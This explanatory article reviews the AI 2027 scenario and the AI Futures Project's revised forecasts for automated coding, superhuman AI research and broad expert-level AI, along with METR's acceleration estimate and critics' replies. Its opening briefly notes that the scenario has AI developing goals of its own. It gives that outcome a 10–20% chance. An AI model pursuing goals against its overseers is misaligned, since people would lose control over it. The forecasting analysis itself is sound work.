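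AI 2027 depicts faster progress than its authors' median forecasts at the time. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in the AXRP interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that any single detail in such a story is unlikely to come true. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story. The group publishes its actual forecasts separately, as probabilities for a range of dates.

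### Three milestones

The forecasts use three milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do all white-collar work.

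The definitions of AC and SAR compare AI working alone with people working alone, so a company can reach either milestone while people are still useful. Suppose a company's engineers and AI together finish 100 projects a month, AI alone would finish 50, and the engineers alone would finish 10. The company has an Automated Coder, even though dismissing its engineers would halve its output.

Clerical work is part of white-collar work, so a forecaster who gives a date for TED-AI must expect AI to be capable of clerical work by that date at the latest. AI could match a competent accounts clerk long before it matches the best experts in every field.

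All three dates are for when AI gains a capability, and since August the group has forecast what would happen if AI companies went as fast as they technically could. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a worldwide voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. If companies did slow down, AI could miss these dates without proving the forecasts wrong.

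### How the model gets from coding to faster progress

The group's AI Futures Model simulates AI progress many times under different assumptions. Its main quantity is effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods. Each simulation has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. As effective compute grows, AI does a larger share of the coding in AI research, following an S-shaped curve. The model combines this with the work of human engineers.
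2. AI automates research judgement, which the forecasters call "research taste". This is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean.
3. Both improvements speed up progress. The company runs its experiments more efficiently and learns more from each one, so it finds better methods sooner. These produce AI that is better still at coding and research.

Research taste matters so much because companies have limited computing power for experiments. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and five of them lead to an improvement. If AI writes all the code instantly but the company can still run only 100 experiments, it will still get five improvements. Someone with better judgement might get 20 from the same 100. In the August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland estimated that the best researcher's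 taste is worth about four times the median researcher's.

Progress keeps getting faster only if better AI adds to research effort faster than improvements become harder to find. In a simplified version of the loop, each doubling of the efficiency of AI methods multiplies research effort by a, and the next doubling takes d times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes d/a times as long as the one before. The table assumes that d is 1.5 and that the first doubling takes a year.

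| Growth in research effort per doubling (a) | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 9, 7, 5 | Progress speeds up |
| 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays steady |
| 1.2 | 12, 15, 19, 23 | Progress fades |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. No real process can do that, so eventually *a* must fall or *d* must rise. Diminishing returns raise *d* as researchers use up the easier improvements. A shortage of computing power lowers *a*, because extra coders and researchers have to wait for the same machines. Training adds a further delay, because a new method can't improve the AI researchers until the company has trained a model with it. The group added this delay to the model in August, which made a very fast take-off less likely.

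Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarised its response to people who expect limited computing power to stop AI from speeding up its own development. In a passage reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *AI 2027* page, he writes that smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI's growth since 2020 came from better methods. If methods improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed constant, AI as a whole would improve five times as fast (½ × 10). This answers the claim that progress must stop when computing power stops growing, but Alexander assumes the tenfold gain, and researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

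The AI Futures Model treats this limit as stricter than some other estimates do. According to Redwood Research, the model requires staff to work about eight times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, while Ryan Greenblatt guesses they would have to work about five times as fast.

### How the dates moved

The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts changed. The dates are medians for AC unless marked otherwise. In April 2025 the group used a similar but slightly harder milestone, the "superhuman coder".

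| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Most of the authors thought 2027 or 2028 the likeliest | 2030 | Trend in METR's time horizon |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, with smaller speed-ups from AI before it fully automates coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and company revenue added as evidence |
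| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 (median was end of 2028) | SAR median in 2027 (was about 2030) | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The group's move in December to later dates attracted press coverage, and in January the group published a clarification. Longterm Wiki summarises it as showing that the forecasters' medians had changed gradually. Alexander also defended the changes, writing in a comment in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *AI Futures Project* that the forecasters were following their calculations and reported new results when they got them. He found it ironic that they had moved to later dates just as other people were moving to earlier ones.

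The April 2026 revision depended on METR's time horizon. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC required, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 depends on the doublings speeding up, which his model allows. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, 10.7 doublings short of a working year of 2,000 hours. At four months each, these doublings would end in September 2029, more than a year after his date. If each took 10% less time than the one before, for example, they would end in May 2028.

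In August the group switched to coding uplift as its preferred evidence, because it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need. The simplest version of the new method assumes that uplift minus 1 (the gain from AI) doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now u and an AC requires U, then log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) more doublings are needed.

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His forecast from the full model was earlier, partly because the gain grows faster as AI gets close to automating all coding.

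This method still depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from METR's second trial of programmers, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. Starting from that value would delay the date by two years, to spring 2030. The average uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April would bring it forward to September 2027.

The revenue method extrapolates the relationship between AI capabilities and the leading company's sales to the level of sales that the forecasters associate with AC. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from uplift, revenue and time horizons, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is only weak support, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured inputs that fitted their existing views.

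The full August forecasts for AC show how much the three forecasters disagreed:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their early dates are five months apart, but their late dates differ by 40 years. All three considered 2027 possible and disagreed mainly about how long automation could take if something went wrong.

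### How well AI 2027 predicted 2025

The group also checks its dates by comparing the story with later events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares how fast each measurable quantity moved with its pace in the story. For example, in the story the leading AI company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

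| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in METR's 80% time horizon | As in the original graph | 66% of the predicted pace |

The graph of time horizons contained an error. The real horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the graph. Across all the quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, or about 75% with data up to July 2026. The August revision gave a range of 70–90%.

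In the story, coding is automated about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives about 32 months after. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take about 32 and 49 months, which gives December 2027 and May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the dates back to about mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were also accurate. It predicted that assistants able to use a computer would attract attention but few regular users, and that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects into one, but this did not happen.

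Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% figure mostly reflects measures such as test scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that research uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI speeds up research. The objection is a good one because the story's events in 2027 depend on research uplift more than on any other measure in the list.

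### How a doubling became 1.7

METR's assessment provided new evidence about this measure. METR estimated that progress had become twice as fast and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project concluded from these estimates that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The figure follows if the causes of the acceleration multiply. AI's part is then 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the part due to everything else is 2^0.2, or 1.15. Together they give 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. If the causes add up instead, AI's part is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference. The two estimates from METR matter much more:

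| Total acceleration | AI's part if it caused 80% | AI's part if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 (Toby Ord's estimate) | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.41 | 1.73 |

In AI 2027, AI speeds up progress this much about five months later than METR's estimate implies. The scenario had therefore gone from too fast to too slow on this measure, though it was still too fast on many others.

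Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would need to provide an uplift of about 3.7 to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by November, which would make progress about 1.4 times as fast even if AI helped equally with all other research work. This is consistent with what Lifland and colleagues found using Kokotajlo's August model, the fastest of the three: a less than 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

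### Six methods for dating automated research

After METR's report, the group dated SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
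| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first method gives the earliest date partly because the simulations that match the 1.7 figure usually have AI reaching the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. It also includes further speed-ups from automation, which most of the other methods leave out. The dates became later when the group also required the simulations to match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026.

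The calculation based on uplift per index point gives two dates, depending on when AI began to speed up research. The date is December 2027 if staff's own reports of uplift are accurate, and July 2027 if AI contributed almost nothing until a year ago, because its contribution must have grown faster since then.

Most of the methods behind the six dates rely on Anthropic's recent figures or on METR's interpretation of them, so a mistake there would shift several dates in the same direction. In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if better software can keep speeding up progress without more computers.

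After considering all this, every forecaster thought SAR was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These figures imply a short gap between the two milestones. If a forecaster gives SAR a 75% chance of arriving in 2027, and TED-AI can only come after it, then a 35% chance of TED-AI means it arrives by the end of the year in nearly half of the cases where SAR does (35/75). With a 65% chance, it does so in almost nine out of ten. In February, Lifland had expected the whole path from automated coding to superintelligence to take about two years.

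### Whether the evidence justifies 2027

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind the November revision, because Anthropic removed it from METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried about fast progress, agreed that the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

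Evidence that a forecaster can't check should change a strong prior opinion less than evidence that anyone can check. Suppose the 4% chance that Kokotajlo's August model gave the 1.7 was correct, and that METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. After METR's report, the chance that the figure is true would be 0.024/(0.024 + 0.096), or 20%. If METR would report it falsely just 2% of the time, the chance would be 56%. The method that gives February 2027 leaves out this calculation and assumes the 1.7 is true.

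The 4% was probably too low. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. The group also thinks its model was wrong somewhere but has not yet established where. If the model was flawed, keeping only the simulations that match one new number does not make it reliable, and the date of February 2027 deserves more doubt. If the model was sound, METR's figure deserves more doubt instead.

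Lifland and colleagues' argument does not depend on that date. They describe METR's report as the largest of many influences on their views. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They asked for corrections but thought errors were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. The slower methods in the table still give late 2027 or 2028.

Another weakness is that the dates depend heavily on assumptions about acceleration. In the earlier example, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If AC required a horizon of 1,000 working years instead of one, the date would move only from May 2028 to early 2029, because the later doublings take so little time. With steady four-month doublings, the same change would move the date from 2029 to 2033. A forecaster who assumes this kind of acceleration will get an early date almost regardless of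 how hard the task is.

The blogger titotal criticised the use of such curves in the 2025 model, and the group replied. The group's move to coding uplift in August partly answers the criticism, since forecasters disagree less about how much uplift AC requires. The November methods partly bring the problem back, because most extend a trend measured over only a few months. At the low end of METR's range, AI's part of the acceleration would be 1.23, barely above the 1.2 estimated for May, leaving almost no upward trend to extend.

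Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the November revision but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He argues that past measurements are noisy and that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates. He also thinks some people reacted too strongly to METR because they had ignored similar statements from the AI companies for months. In *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029.

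His estimate is easier to defend than the group's. METR's findings are a good reason to prefer earlier dates than the ones given in August, but SAR requires AI to choose research questions and notice its own mistakes, and METR's figures are little evidence of either ability. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human help. As Naam notes, their reliability on such work has also grown more slowly than AI 2027 predicted.

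Other critics accept that AI may improve quickly but expect organisations to change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay also published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025 they and several of the AI 2027 forecasters published an article on the points they agree on.

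Large companies can be slow to adopt AI. In *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI says he still occasionally comes across Fortune 100 companies that have not adopted coding agents at all. Ryan Petersen, who runs the freight company Flexport, says a large European logistics company told him it couldn't use AI because of German workers' councils.

Slow adoption at logistics companies has little effect on the date of SAR, because only one AI company has to build it. AI companies have already reorganised much of their research around agents. Their own delays, such as training runs that last for months and decisions that people insist on approving, matter more. In August Halstead allowed for such delays by giving a 25% chance that the step from AC to TED-AI would take at least six months, regardless of the speed the model predicted.

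Slow organisations matter much more for clerical work. Even if TED-AI arrived at the end of 2027, it would only make it possible to automate office work. An office that adopted it at once, but shrank only by leaving vacancies unfilled, could still employ about half its clerks at the start of 2032.
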